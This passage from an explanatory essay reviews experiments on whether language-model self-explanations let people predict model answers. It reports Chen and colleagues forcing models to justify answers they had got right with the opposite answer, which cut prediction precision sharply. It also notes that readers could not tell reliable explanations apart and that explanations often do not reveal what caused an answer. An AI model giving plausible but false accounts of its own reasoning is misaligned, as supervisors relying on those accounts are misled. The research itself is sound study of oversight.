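To include explanations they knew were false, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and forced it to justify the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which is worse than guessing, so relevant but false explanations led to wrong predictions about 62% of the time. This does not show that readers believed the explanations, because they were told to follow them wherever they applied. The score measures how reliable an explanation is for someone who trusts it, whether or not the actual reader had doubts.

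Chen and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the reliable explanations by asking them to rate plausibility, meaning how factually correct and coherent an explanation was. The ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). Noisy ratings alone cannot account for this, since different raters' scores had a correlation of 0.388. But the comparison covered only the four ordinary kinds of explanation, which did not differ much in precision. The relationship might have been stronger if the comparison had included the forced explanations, which predicted worse and presumably looked worse too. People may be able to reject a blatantly bad justification and still be unable to pick the more reliable of two good-looking ones.

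*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) collects predictions in two phases, first without the model's explanation and then with it, as in Hase and Bansal's earlier experiments. Both people and language models make the predictions, so researchers can check whether an explanation that helps a model also helps a person. The study also compares several ways of changing the questions, including small, controlled edits. This matters because a model that writes the new questions may choose ones that suit the explanation.

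### Reading for predictions and reading for causes

Chen's results are more encouraging for self-explanations. People who followed an ordinary explanation predicted the model's answers far more accurately than people who followed a forced one, so an explanation's content can greatly affect predictions. Some of that difference may come from false facts in the forced explanations rather than from anything about the model's reasoning. The results also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones.

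Levy's results do not contradict this, because an explanation can predict a model's answers without showing how the model reached them, just as the false story about the key predicts the corridor robot's usual moves. Chen and colleagues found a hint of this in language models. They compared reasoning written before the answer, which could have influenced it, with explanations written afterwards, which could not, and neither kind was clearly more precise.

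A model's explanation may help a reader predict how the model will answer a similar question, although about one in five predictions in Chen's experiment were wrong and the wording did not show which ones. The explanation is much less useful for finding the step that caused a mistake, since Levy's participants could rarely identify what had caused even the next sentence.

Both experiments used single questions, which are easy to change and ask again. An agent that has worked on a website for an hour or already bought a ticket is harder to rerun, so its supervisor is more likely to rely on reading its explanation. When it is possible to ask again, a changed question, such as the one about pork belly, reveals more about an explanation like GPT-4's than another careful reading would.
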